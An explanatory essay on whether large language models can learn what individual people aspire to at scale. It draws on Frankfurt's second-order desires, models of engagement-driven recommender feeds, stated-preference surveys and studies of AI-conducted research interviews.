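# Can Large Language Models Learn What Individual People Aspire To, and Do It for Millions?

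## What does the claim say?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude use these models. In the last few years, researchers, companies and commentators have proposed that the models can learn what individual people want their lives to become, and can do so for millions of people. Online platforms record what millions of people click on and watch, but nobody can learn much about a person's hopes from those records. A skilled interviewer can learn those hopes, but needs several hours with each person. According to the claim, a language model can do the interviewer's work for as many people as a platform serves.

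*Behavior Latticing* (2026), by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, gives the example of a student in an introductory computer science course. With a sorting assignment due within a day and a newspaper article to finish, she has ChatGPT do the assignment. She also wants to master the subject, and has asked the chatbot how an undergraduate gets into research. A system that went by her behaviour would conclude that she likes having her homework done for her, and would offer to do the next assignment faster. To help her, it would need to recognise that she cares about learning, that her other commitments leave too little time for it, and that she would rather be someone who did the assignment herself. In the example, an assistant with this information schedules study time in her calendar.

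### Wanting to want

Philosophers have terms for her predicament, and much of this vocabulary comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", which course notes from Pomona College go through page by page. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. For example, Frankfurt describes a doctor treating addicts who wants to feel their craving in order to understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. More often, a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare has an example that could be the student's own: "I want to want to concentrate on my work."

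Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to take it. He sides with the desire not to take it, but takes it anyway. He can meaningfully say, odd as it sounds, that the force moving him is not his own. A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may feel the same conflict but doesn't care which desire wins. A third, the willing addict, is delighted to be addicted. *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* (2017), an article in *Mind*, defends Frankfurt's view that the willing addict is morally responsible for taking the drug and the unwilling one is not, although neither can control whether he takes it.

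All three men take the drug, and an observer who recorded only when and how often they took it could end up with identical records for each. A system that learns from behaviour alone has only this kind of record. *So, Tell Me What Users Want, What They Really, Really Want!* (Lyngs, Binns and colleagues, 2018) describes the engineering version of this problem. Some methods infer a person's goals from her actions by assuming that she acts optimally, apart from random slips. Applied to a smoker who keeps trying and failing to quit, such a method may infer that he prefers to smoke.

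A system should not always side with the second-order desire. The Pomona notes raise the question of whether such desires are always what a person really wants, and in some cases they are not. Suppose the student's wish to love computer science is really her parents' wish, which she absorbed early and never examined, while the pull towards the newspaper is her own. An assistant that protected her study time would then be serving her parents' wish. The notes also raise the question of why anyone should stop at the second order, since a person can have desires about her second-order desires.

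### Preference, value, reflective goal, aspiration

Four words are central to this subject, and writers often use them interchangeably. The example of the student can show how they differ.

A *preference* ranks one option above another. Tonight the student ranks a finished assignment above an evening of work on sorting algorithms. Her revealed preference, which an observer infers from what she does, is for using the chatbot, but her stated preference, which she reports when asked, may well be for doing the work herself. Behaviour is a poor guide even to plain desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if desire were just a disposition to act, a woman who stutters would count as wanting to stutter. A better theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. On that theory, the student does not desire to stay ignorant, even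 though her habit keeps her ignorant.

A *value* is something the student holds to be worth having or doing, and she can still hold it on an evening when she feels no pull towards it. *Reasons, Desires and Intentional Actions* distinguishes a weak sense of wanting from a strong one. In the weak sense, people want to go to the dentist even if they find the prospect repugnant. In roughly this sense, the student wants to work through the sorting exercise.

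A *reflective goal* is an aim a person endorses after thinking it over, such as "finish this course on my own work", whether or not her present behaviour serves it. Such a goal is more definite than a value, but it is still hard to pin down what a person endorses on reflection. Lyngs and colleagues point out that people's answers shift with how the options are framed and when the question is asked, and they ask whether to count the latest answer or an average over the last day, week or year. No choice is neutral, so anyone who builds a system to find reflective goals has to decide which reflections count, for example whether to use a student's answer from Sunday morning or from midnight before the deadline.

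An *aspiration* is a reflective goal of becoming a certain kind of person, or of coming to value something one does not yet fully value. Perhaps the student wants to become someone who finds algorithms beautiful. She cannot say exactly what she wants, because she would need the expertise to appreciate it. The philosopher Agnes Callard has built a theory around this puzzle. Shoppers face a milder form of it. *Beyond expert users* (2026) observes that a customer who has never heard of lug depth (the depth of the tread on a boot) cannot answer a question about it. An automated shopping assistant has to explain the feature before the customer has any preference to report. The boot buyer can learn enough in a minute, but the student may need years and will change along the way, so an interviewer who asks about her aspiration today cannot simply collect a finished answer.

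### Thick description and its price

Social scientists have long known how to record aims and meanings of this sort. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz called such a record thick description, because it describes behaviour together with its context and its meaning to the person. The standard example is Bronisław Malinowski's study of the Kula ring, in which Trobriand Islanders crossed dangerous water in small boats to trade necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. A list of the exchanges alone would make the voyages seem irrational. Malinowski showed that the islanders made them because the objects were marks of achievement and standing.

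Thick description takes a trained person a long time, so there are thick accounts of few people and thin data, meaning facts and figures without their context, on very many. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) traces this pattern to a point that the political scientist James C. Scott made about states. A government that asked every citizen what she wanted would get answers too varied to process, so it counts things it can standardise. Platforms do the same. A music service can count the clicks before a listener settles on a song, but it has no record of whether she is working or has friends round. Thick and thin don't correspond exactly to words and numbers, since a remark can be thin and several measurements together can carry some context.

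Until recently, only people could write and interpret thick descriptions, and there were never enough anthropologists for the task. Kommers and colleagues argue that language models loosen this constraint because they can now do part of the work.

Developers train a large language model on a huge amount of text until it predicts well how a passage continues, and then train it further to follow instructions. Many models also accept images, including screenshots. A questionnaire fixes its questions, and often its possible answers, before anyone replies. With a language model, an analyst can ask questions afterwards, in ordinary words, about material that nobody produced for the purpose, such as chats, a diary or a week of screen records. Zhao and colleagues do this with chat logs and screenshots, in a method they call behaviour latticing. However, a model can produce a plausible but unfounded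 account of someone's motives as readily as a sound one.

The most concrete proposal from Kommers and colleagues builds on qualitative coding, a routine procedure in social science. A researcher studying distress in social media posts, for example, carefully defines one sign of it, such as how punctuation changes when people are enraged, and assistants then score each post from 0 to 3. Every study needs its own definition, usually written by an expert. Kommers and colleagues propose having a language model write a new definition for each situation and apply it, while professional coders code a sample of the same material as a check. The output is still a number, but it is based on a verbal account.

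They name five challenges, and none of them is a detail.

- Meaning depends on context. A request to a chatbot at eleven at night means one thing before a deadline and another in the holidays, and no fixed list of variables such as country or language will capture the difference.
- There is no single correct reading. The student's request might express laziness, sensible triage or fear of failing, and a system should keep rival interpretations alive. As early evidence that models can handle this, Kommers and colleagues cite work on dog whistles, phrases that sound harmless to the public and carry a coded message to a chosen audience.
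- A good description needs both the person's own terms and an analyst's distance. A gambler talks of slot machines where an AI researcher talks of "n-armed bandits", and neither vocabulary should displace the other.
- What something means is a different question from how much it means. A student who rates her studies 8 out of 10 for meaningfulness has not told anyone what they mean to her. How to get from the one answer to the other is, on their account, an open problem.
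- People make meaning as they go along. Psychologists have found that people rate the same events as more or less meaningful depending on the story around them. A chatbot that retells the student's week to her may therefore alter the aims it was supposed to record.

*Meaning Is Not A Metric* is a position paper and reports no experiment. It focuses on cultural meaning, which is what a symbol or practice signifies within a community. It leaves for later what an individual finds worthwhile, which the student's case depends on. The paper openly acknowledges the risk of repeating the history of social media, in which an attempt to measure what really matters produces a narrower measure that is mistaken for it.

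### Three claims in one

The claim about language models runs together three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. The result is about an individual.
2. It concerns her reflective goals and not just her habits.
3. The method works for very many people, at acceptable cost and error.

A model that knows what undergraduates tend to want can write a persuasive paragraph about a student without having learned anything about her. That general knowledge is still useful. *Revealing life preferences through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) explores whether models trained on human writing can reveal stable patterns in how people value different outcomes in life. But to show that a model has learned what an individual student aspires to, a test has to show that the paragraph fits her better than it fits a classmate.

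Zhao and colleagues give an example that helps clarify the second claim. A user they call Amy writes her paper in Overleaf, an online editor, which is an accurate but shallow fact about her. They also say she prefers Overleaf because it supports her image of herself as a serious academic, which attributes a motive to her. This motive still may not be a reflective goal, because Amy might recognise it and wish she were rid of it, as the unwilling addict does. A test of the second claim therefore has to establish that she endorses the aim, not just that it explains what she does.

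The most impressive numbers concern scale. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 people in 159 countries and 70 languages in a single week, which shows that a model can hold that many conversations. But the company wanted to learn about its users as a group, and its analysis placed each person's main wish in one of nine categories, so the headline result left out most of what was particular to each person. Zhao and colleagues kept those details and tested their assistant on 12 people. How much error is acceptable also depends on the use. If a platform with 100 million users were wrong about one in twenty, it would hold false descriptions of five million people's aims. That would be tolerable for recommending books, but much less so for an assistant that rearranges their calendars.

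### Who makes the claim

No one person originated the claim. Lyngs and colleagues trace the wish behind it to the 1960s, when Warren Teitelman argued under the motto "Do What I Mean" that computers should act on what a user intended, even when she mistyped the command. Critics replied that his programs followed Teitelman's intentions instead of the user's.

*Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) comes closest to stating this claim. It imagines software agents, built on language models, that choose what a person sees online. Such an agent could discuss her values with her and so help her honour her second-order preferences, "about what you want to want". *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) adds that each user should be able to inspect and correct the system's record of her preferences. Konstantina Christakopoulou, who works on recommender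 systems, describes a more modest aim of uncovering users' "interests, needs and goals" from their activity on a platform. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) extends the idea from individuals to institutions, with what it calls thick models of value.

Companies make the claim more boldly. Anthropic says that its interviewer bridges the usual trade-off between depth and volume in qualitative research, but it does not promise to steer people's lives. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does. In *Personal Superintelligence*, dated 30 July 2025, he describes an AI that "knows us deeply, understands our goals" and helps each user become "the person you aspire to be". In a later essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta promises free versions for billions of people. Together, the two essays assert all three parts of the claim, and Zuckerberg illustrates them with an example from his own household,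 where an agent plans the weekend baking with his daughter. The Next Web's *Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘personal superintelligence’ pitch lands as a Rorschach test* contrasts the promise with Meta's record on privacy and attention.

Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, gives the popular version of the claim in his Every article *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin*. He compares social media to a diner where a customer orders an omelette but gets cake because the waiter saw him glance at it, whereas "LLMs believe what you say, not just what you click." But a student who types "solve this problem" has also said what she wants, and a system that takes her at her word will do her homework for her. One of Shipper's readers objected that platforms could always have taken people's explicit preferences into account, but chose not to because catering to impulse paid better.

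## Why do clicks and surveys miss what people want to want?

A platform run only to make its users happy could still fail them. Shipper's reader blamed the money, and advertising does reward platforms for holding people's attention. But Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* that the problem starts earlier, with the assumption that what people do shows what they want.

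They compare the platform to the host of a party where a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips and want more, or he may hope, even as he reaches for the next one, that somebody will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could refill it without worrying about this. A restaurant at least knows what is in its food. A platform rarely observes what its users get out of a video, and it can pick the ones they can't stop watching from a vast stock.

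Platforms rely on users' behaviour partly because they have so many posts to sort. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of Twitter (now X) together write around 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred. The goal of keeping people entertained doesn't help a platform decide which post to show next, but a computer can easily rank posts by how likely a given user is to reply to them.

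### Chips and salad

In the model that Kleinberg and colleagues build, a user meets a stream of items, such as short videos, one after another. Two selves share control of her viewing. The deliberate self, which they label system 2, looks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. The impulsive self, system 1, reacts only to the item on the screen, and reacts faster. If an item appeals to it, she goes straight on to the next one without deciding anything. Four quantities determine what happens:

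- v̄ is the average value of an item to the deliberate self, for as long as she is interested.
- W is the value of whatever else she could be doing with the time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that she still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. They call this moreishness, after the quality that makes people eat one more chip.

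A session then has two parts. While she is interested, she watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v̄ − W from each. Once she has had enough, impulse may carry her through another p/(1 − p) items on average, which give her nothing and cost her W apiece. Adding the two parts together gives:

Expected welfare = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Expected viewing = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The deliberate self foresees all this, so if her welfare would come out below zero she stays away.

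Suppose the student from the computer science course can choose between two video feeds. On both, a video is worth 3 units to her while she is interested, and spending that time on something else is worth 1.

| | Feed A | Feed B |
|---|---|---|
| Span, q | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Moreishness, p | 0.2 | 0.84 |
| Videos she wants | 10 | 5 |
| Videos after she has had enough | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| Total viewing | 10.25 | 10.25 |
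| Welfare | 10 × 2 − 0.25 = 19.75 | 5 × 2 − 5.25 = 4.75 |

The two feeds produce the same viewing records, but feed A is worth about four times as much to her. The operator of feed B can lengthen her sessions by raising p alone. As p approaches 0.91, viewing climbs to 15 videos and her welfare falls to zero. If p rises slightly further, she suddenly quits, though the operator has seen only steady growth until then. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises viewing leaves the user with no net benefit.

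Viewing can also grow when the span is higher but each item is worth less, as when a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching to learn what one short video could have taught them. Whenever the feed with the most viewing is not the best one for the user, either it has this problem or it is more moreish. Appeals to impulse are not always harmful, since videos that hook people may also be more enjoyable, and up to a point the added pleasure can outweigh the wasted time. If nothing on offer is very moreish and all of it is worth about the same, engagement is a good guide to welfare.

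A platform can find out which case it is in by asking its users. On feed B, the student would report that she wanted to watch five videos but watched ten. Such answers are far scarcer than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to check how far platforms can trust engagement. They warn against simply minimising regret, because a user who never opens the app has no regret about using it.

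The model assumes that the deliberate self's preferences are the person's actual ones. A reader of Frankfurt might object that a person can deliberate carefully about how to satisfy a desire she would rather not have. The model also represents everything a person values about a video with a single number. An operator who knew all four quantities for the student would know how long she would watch if stopping were easy, but not that she hopes to become a researcher.

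### The inversion problem

"The inversion problem", a 2024 article by the three authors and Jens Ludwig, argues that algorithms should infer people's mental states and not just predict their behavior. Zhao and colleagues cite it.

*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) is about robots and control systems, but it has useful terms for the difference. A forward model predicts what a person will do from her preferences. An inverse model infers her needs and desires from what she did. A system that deals with people usually needs both, the paper notes. The two feeds show why inverse models are harder to build. An operator sees one quantity, ten videos, and at least two sets of hidden quantities would produce it. Another month of viewing records would make the figure more precise without making either explanation more likely. People also adapt to the systems that track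 them. The student may leave a celebrity story unopened, though she would enjoy it, because she knows that one click will bring her twenty more.

People sometimes do the same thing for opposite reasons, such as replying to a post because they admire it or because it infuriates them. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) looked for the consequences on X. In September and October 2024, the researchers recruited 715 American users, who reported their values and installed a browser extension that collected their feeds. A language model trained on human judgements labelled each post for 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. The researchers then compared what each user said she valued, what the accounts she followed were posting, and which of those posts X's algorithm favoured.

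People had followed accounts that broadly matched their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the values the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with their own, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), whose correlation was slightly positive in a replication.

The users' own actions suggest an explanation. The posts they liked and reposted matched their stated values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was close to zero, and for Democrats it was slightly negative. Yet X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues therefore suspect a loop in which a user argues with a post, and the algorithm treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows the user more such posts. They have not shown that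 this happens, and they say the mechanism still needs to be tested in an experiment. Their analysis of individual actions is based on 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Still, the difference between likes and replies is what we would expect if people reply both to posts they agree with and to posts they object to.

### Asking about each post

If behaviour is so ambiguous, a platform might instead rank posts by what users say they want to see. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues simulated such a feed for Twitter and compared it with the real one. They recruited 806 American users over two weeks in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension collected the first ten tweets picked by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm, and the researchers fetched the ten most recent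 tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read all the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

The algorithm's selection was angrier than the chronological one by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). It also contained more partisan tweets and more hostility towards political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and it left readers feeling worse about the other side. Participants liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06.

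Milli and colleagues then built the feed based on stated preference. They scored each of the roughly twenty tweets a participant rated 1 if she wanted more like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she did not want more, and kept the top ten. These ten expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety than the tweets in the engagement feed, and more happiness, and were less partisan and hostile.

The improvement had a drawback, because nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same because readers were content with it. Milli and colleagues partly fixed this by breaking ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, which cut hostility sharply without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

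The stated-preference feed was an exploratory re-ranking that nobody used. It drew on a very small pool of tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had chosen, so civil tweets from opponents may have been too scarce to rise to the top. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and some may have tired after twenty rounds of questions. Even with a larger pool, "Do you want to be shown tweets like this?" invites only a few seconds' thought about a tweet. A person can answer it truthfully every time without ever mentioning that she would like to spend less time on Twitter.

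### In defence of revealed preference

Economists have traditionally trusted choices over survey answers, for good reasons. Answering a question requires giving up almost nothing, whereas a choice uses time or money that the person could have spent on something else. Respondents may say what they think the researcher hopes to hear, and their answers may not predict what they do. They also describe the people they would like to be. The student might tell a survey that she wants lectures on algorithms, and then open a comedy after a ten-hour day. The comedy may have been just what she needed rather than a lapse. A feed made up only of what users think they ought to watch could also be so dreary that nobody would open it, so it wouldn't help them meet their higher aims.

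Some of the evidence above supports this defence. On the whole, Milli's participants slightly preferred what the engagement algorithm gave them. In Epstein's study, the accounts people followed and the posts they liked and reposted reflected their values reasonably well. Behaviour carries a good deal of information about what people care about, but some kinds carry much more than others. The defence is strongest for acts that require a moment's decision, such as following an account. Lingering on a video requires no decision, and the defence fails for the 5.25 videos that the student watched on feed B after she had had enough, because that time was a loss to her and did not indicate what the videos were worth.

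Platforms can combine clicks and surveys, and many already do. Milli and colleagues report on a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many companies predict users' answers to surveys about individual posts and use those predictions in their rankings, and that this can improve retention. But engagement still dominates the rankings, because survey answers are rare and hard to predict, and because companies that sell advertising gain from longer visits.

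Both sides of this argument assume that a recommendation is good if it satisfies the user's preferences, and they disagree only about where to find those preferences. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, challenge that assumption. Researchers usually describe recommender systems as estimating what users prefer in order to recommend things that are good for them. This description justifies the systems morally, on the grounds that people's lives go better when they get what they prefer. The justification needs an account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and Khosrowi and Beck argue that the research has no coherent one. They say it relies on old economic theories that decades of work in the behavioural sciences and philosophy have since contradicted. They also doubt that recommender systems hold any genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

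Some recommendations can be justified despite their objection. A bookshop can recommend a thriller without a theory of the good life if it claims only that the customer may enjoy it. A company that claims to make its users' lives better has more to justify, and replacing clicks with survey answers does not provide that justification. The company would still have to say which of the student's preferences matter to how well her life goes, and even perfect estimates of all of them from a language model would not answer that question.

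### A million choices

Surveys can ask about much more than tweets. In *What Do People Want?* (2025), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, the economists Daniel Benjamin, Kristen Cooper and colleagues asked people to weigh the parts of a good life against one another. They collected over a million choices from 3,358 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The questions covered 126 aspects of well-being, including "Your physical health", "Your sense of purpose" and "You being a winner in life".

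A respondent first rated her present level of an aspect from 0 to 100. She then chose between small changes, such as 2 more points of physical health or 6 more points of feeling happy. If she chose health, a point of health was worth more than three times as much to her as a point of happiness, unless she chose by mistake. Benjamin and colleagues varied the sizes of the changes at random over many such choices, so they could estimate how much a point of each aspect was worth relative to the average aspect.

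Their main estimates come from the 896 people who each made roughly 640 choices, enough to cover all 126 aspects. Family, financial security and health ranked highest. Among parents, a point of their children's health was worth 67 times as much as a point of the average aspect. Satisfaction with life, which many studies of happiness treat as the thing to measure, was worth only about twice the average, and status ranked near the bottom. People differed far more within demographic groups than between them, so the student's age, sex and income would reveal little about which trade-offs she would make.

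To test whether people were idealising themselves, the researchers also asked respondents how far someone might play down a wish for each aspect to avoid looking bad. The answers explained about 15 per cent of the variation in the estimates, and correcting for them left the ranking nearly unchanged. People who were mainly trying to impress would have ranked "You feeling generous" higher than 107th out of 126. However, the correction works on averages, so it cannot show whether a particular respondent was flattering herself. All the choices were also hypothetical, because researchers cannot give people extra points of health. Benjamin and colleagues cite earlier work on purchases in which hypothetical answers exaggerated how much people would pay in total, but not how much extra they would pay for an improvement.

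So a careful survey can measure what people want with some precision, but it is much more trouble to learn from it why they want it. One woman may put a high value on another point of health because she is ill, and another because she is an athlete who cares about health more than most people do. The first needs a doctor and the second perhaps a coach, but their survey choices could be identical. This is the inversion problem again, with survey answers in place of clicks. Benjamin and colleagues treat the two explanations as a matter of supply and demand. They use people's present levels of each aspect, along with a separate survey, to judge which explanation dominates for that aspect across the whole sample, but this doesn't show which one applies to each woman.

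Fixed survey items also can't capture the specific content of an aim. The student's answers could show how much she would trade for a greater sense of purpose, but not that the purpose was research. Such a survey also can't easily separate what she wants from what she wants to want. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers distinguish value, desire and preference, but expect the differences to be small in their surveys. That may be reasonable for averages over hundreds of people, but the student's difficulty consists of those differences.

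Respondents could give reasons only if they ticked a box to object that a choice made no sense. In a pilot, they could explain the objection in their own words. The main survey listed the common explanations from the pilot, with a text box for anything else. One option was that the two aspects "go hand in hand". If the student ticked it for her sense of purpose and her family's happiness, the researchers would know that she saw a connection between them but would have to ask her what it was.

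## What can a model learn by interviewing people?

The student who ticked "go hand in hand" could explain in a sentence how her sense of purpose relates to her family's happiness, if asked. A language model can ask her by text chat, which removes most of the cost of an interviewer's time. Times Higher Education's *AI chatbot can conduct research interviews on unprecedented scale* reports that one academic tool costs about £3 to £4 per participant.

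### From guide to transcript

Human researchers still first decide what they want to learn and prepare a guide with the main questions and instructions for conducting the conversation. At Anthropic, Claude drafts the guide from the researchers' goals, and the researchers correct it.

Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) publish their full guide in *Conversations at Scale*. It tells the model to act as a professor who specialises in qualitative interviews, fixes the opening question and allows about thirty questions. It also sets rules that they drew from Small and Calarco's book on judging qualitative research. The model should let the respondent raise the topics, ask for particular events instead of generalities, and try to see the world as the respondent does. It should ask one question at a time and never suggest an answer, "not even a broad theme".

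After each reply, the program sends the model these instructions and the whole conversation so far, and the model returns the next question. Suppose the student says she wants to finish her assignments faster. A questionnaire would go on to the next item, but the model can ask "Why is this important to you?", one of the sample follow-ups in the guide, and within a few exchanges she may be talking about research. The model outputs a code when it has covered the outline or she wants to stop, and the program then displays a closing message. In one study, Geiecke and Jaravel added a code that ends the chat and refers the respondent to mental health services if an answer might indicate depression.

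Designers disagree about how much freedom the model should have. In *ConvScale* (2026), which turns a psychological questionnaire into a conversation, a planning component decides after each answer whether to probe further, go on to the next item or stop. The interviewer in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), which spoke to over 1,000 people, follows a script but chooses its follow-ups using a running summary of what it has inferred about the person. More freedom lets the interviewer pursue unexpected answers, but asking everyone the same main questions makes people easier to compare.

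Each interview produces a transcript, and a team with thousands of them has to reduce them to something it can read. Teams usually code transcripts by assigning each interview or passage to categories. Anthropic has Claude do this too. Its researchers check and interpret the themes, and in the study of 80,508 users they also manually reviewed the quotations they published. A model therefore both asks people about their wishes and classifies their answers before those answers become statistics.

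### Eighty thousand conversations

Anthropic invited its users to that study in December 2025. The interviews lasted ten to fifteen minutes and covered hopes, experiences and fears. The main question was: "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" The interviewer then asked what fulfilling this wish would make possible, whether AI had ever taken a step towards it, and how AI might develop in ways the person would object to. Claude gave each person's wish a single category:

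| What people most wanted from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence (handing over routine work to concentrate on the rest) | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation (growth, wellbeing, changed habits) | 13.7% |
| Life management (schedules, mental load) | 13.5% |
| Time freedom (family, friends, hobbies, rest) | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation (curing diseases, reducing poverty) | 9.4% |
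| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

Anthropic counted about a fifth of the wishes as being about becoming someone better by learning, healing or growing. These wishes come closest to aspirations. When the interviewer asked people whether AI had taken a step towards their vision, 81 per cent said yes. The most common worries were that AI is unreliable (27 per cent), that it threatens jobs and the economy (22 per cent) and that it will erode people's control over their own lives (22 per cent).

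Many people began by talking about productivity and changed course when the interviewer asked what it would do for them. Someone who wanted to automate e-mail turned out to want more time with family, whereas a click would have recorded an interest in e-mail software. An office worker in Colombia said that AI had made them more efficient, which had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. However, Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of people who changed their answers in this way, and the 11 per cent under "time freedom" may include many who mentioned their families straight away.

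The interviews also revealed people's desires about their own desires. People who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. They worried more about what the support would do to them than about being denied it. Someone who wants a chatbot's comfort but hopes not to need it roughly resembles Frankfurt's addicts at an earlier stage. Her chat records would show that she keeps returning to the chatbot, but not that she hopes not to need it.

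The percentages describe an unusual group of people, who all already used Claude and were willing to spend a quarter of an hour discussing AI with a product made by Anthropic, the company behind Claude. In a separate Anthropic survey, only 15 per cent of Americans said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, and people who distrust such companies presumably had less reason to accept the invitation. Close to half the interviewees lived in North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 lived in Sub-Saharan Africa. Anthropic at first reported that 67 per cent of people globally view AI positively, but the next day it corrected this to 67 per cent of interviewees.

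The magic wand question also limits the answers because it is about what AI should do for a person. People will seldom mention aims that AI can't obviously serve. A man who most wants to make up with his brother might instead ask for help with his e-mail. The company had good reason to ask about its own product, but the study therefore covers only some of what people want.

The published shares also don't show how well any one person's category fits. One participant saved his conversation and posted it as *anthropic research subject #80,508*. He works at a startup, and he answered the magic wand question by asking for help with "Researching, organizing, planning, exploring and thinking", because small tasks kept him from the core of his side projects. The interviewer asked what this would free him to do. He replied that he wanted to be the conductor of a symphony even though he couldn't play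 all the instruments. His wish could plausibly go under professional excellence, life management or creative expression. Whichever category Claude picked, the statistic leaves out his comparison to a conductor, which is the most informative part of the transcript.

Interviews can also mislead about what people do. In an earlier trial with 1,250 professionals, Anthropic (2025) classified 65 per cent as using AI mainly to work alongside them and 35 per cent as mainly handing tasks over to it. When it analysed conversations with Claude from a different group of people, the figures were 47 and 49 per cent. Part of the gap may come from the difference in groups, but Anthropic also suggests that people described the use they aspire to. All 125 artists, writers and other creative professionals in the trial said they wanted to stay in control of their work. Many then admitted that they sometimes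 didn't, and one artist put the division at "60% AI, 40% my ideas". Such answers can mislead a company about how people use its product, but they are useful evidence of how people would like to use it, and the artist described both.

### Against human interviewers

Geiecke and Jaravel tested their interviewer on seven subjects, including careers, housing and trust in government. They gave twenty transcripts to trained sociologists, two of whom rated each one blind. The raters compared the model with what a human expert could have achieved in the same text chat, and judged it about level with an average expert. Because the expert in this comparison was hypothetical, Geiecke and Jaravel also had sociologists conduct interviews, online and face to face. A separate team graded these alongside the model's interviews, and the model came close to the human experts.

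One of their studies bears directly on reflective goals. They interviewed 466 Americans about what gives their lives meaning, and compared the answers with those that other people typed into ordinary text boxes. The interviewees wrote 142 per cent more words. They mentioned caring for pets as often as religion and spirituality. A researcher who listed possible answers in advance could easily have left out pets. Trump voters were three times as likely as Biden voters to name religion.

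Longer answers are useful only if the follow-up questions draw out something worthwhile. Geiecke and Jaravel cite an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues that compared a language model with a simpler interviewer, which asked the same follow-ups whatever the respondent said. People preferred the language model, but their answers to it were no richer by the researchers' measures. If that holds generally, much of the benefit comes from asking "Can you say more?" and little from understanding the reply. In response, Geiecke and Jaravel point to their own interviews, which sociologists judged to have produced rich material.

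Chopra and Haaland give a better reason to trust the answers. They had a model interview people about why they stayed out of the stock market, and the answers predicted the choices those people made in another survey eight months later. So at least some of what people tell a model still holds after the interview.

Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared human and AI interviewers in a randomised experiment at a university. Forty-one students in one room typed answers to questions about times when they had needed help with their studies. The questions came either from a human interviewer in the next room, who had some training and experience but was not an expert, or from a small language model. All the students knew which they had. The researchers had written the main questions, and the model could only rephrase them, skip any the student had already answered,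 and add follow-ups.

| | Model | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 20 | 21 |
| Median length in minutes | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| Questions per interview | 31 | 14 |
| Characters per answer | 112 | 150 |
| Characters per interview | 3,244 | 1,968 |
| Specificity of answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Relevance of answers, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The model gathered 65 per cent more text than the human interviewers, mainly because it produced a question in 3 seconds and they took 39. Students wrote longer answers to the humans, but with so few interviews this difference could be chance. The humans' apparent advantage in specificity could also be chance, or it could really be as large as 0.7 points on the five-point scale. Guven and colleagues call this the first direct comparison of its kind, but they overlook the interviews that Geiecke and Jaravel's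 sociologists conducted.

A current model would probably do better than the one tested, and so would an expert interviewer meeting people face to face. The human interviewers worked by text chat, without tone of voice or facial expression, and the guide left out the small talk with which interviewers usually put people at ease. The model had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), which is tiny by current standards. It malfunctioned so badly on the first day that the researchers threw out all four of its interviews from that day.

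The skipped questions may matter most for a system that asks about aspirations. Five students used the skip button with the model, 22 times in all, and none used it with a human. Guven and colleagues can't tell whether this was because ignoring a machine is less rude or because the model's follow-ups had become repetitive. Yet some of the 422 French voters whom Geiecke and Jaravel interviewed before the 2024 election liked talking to a model because they felt it didn't judge them. The student may find it easier both to tell a machine that she cheats on her assignments and to refuse to tell it why.

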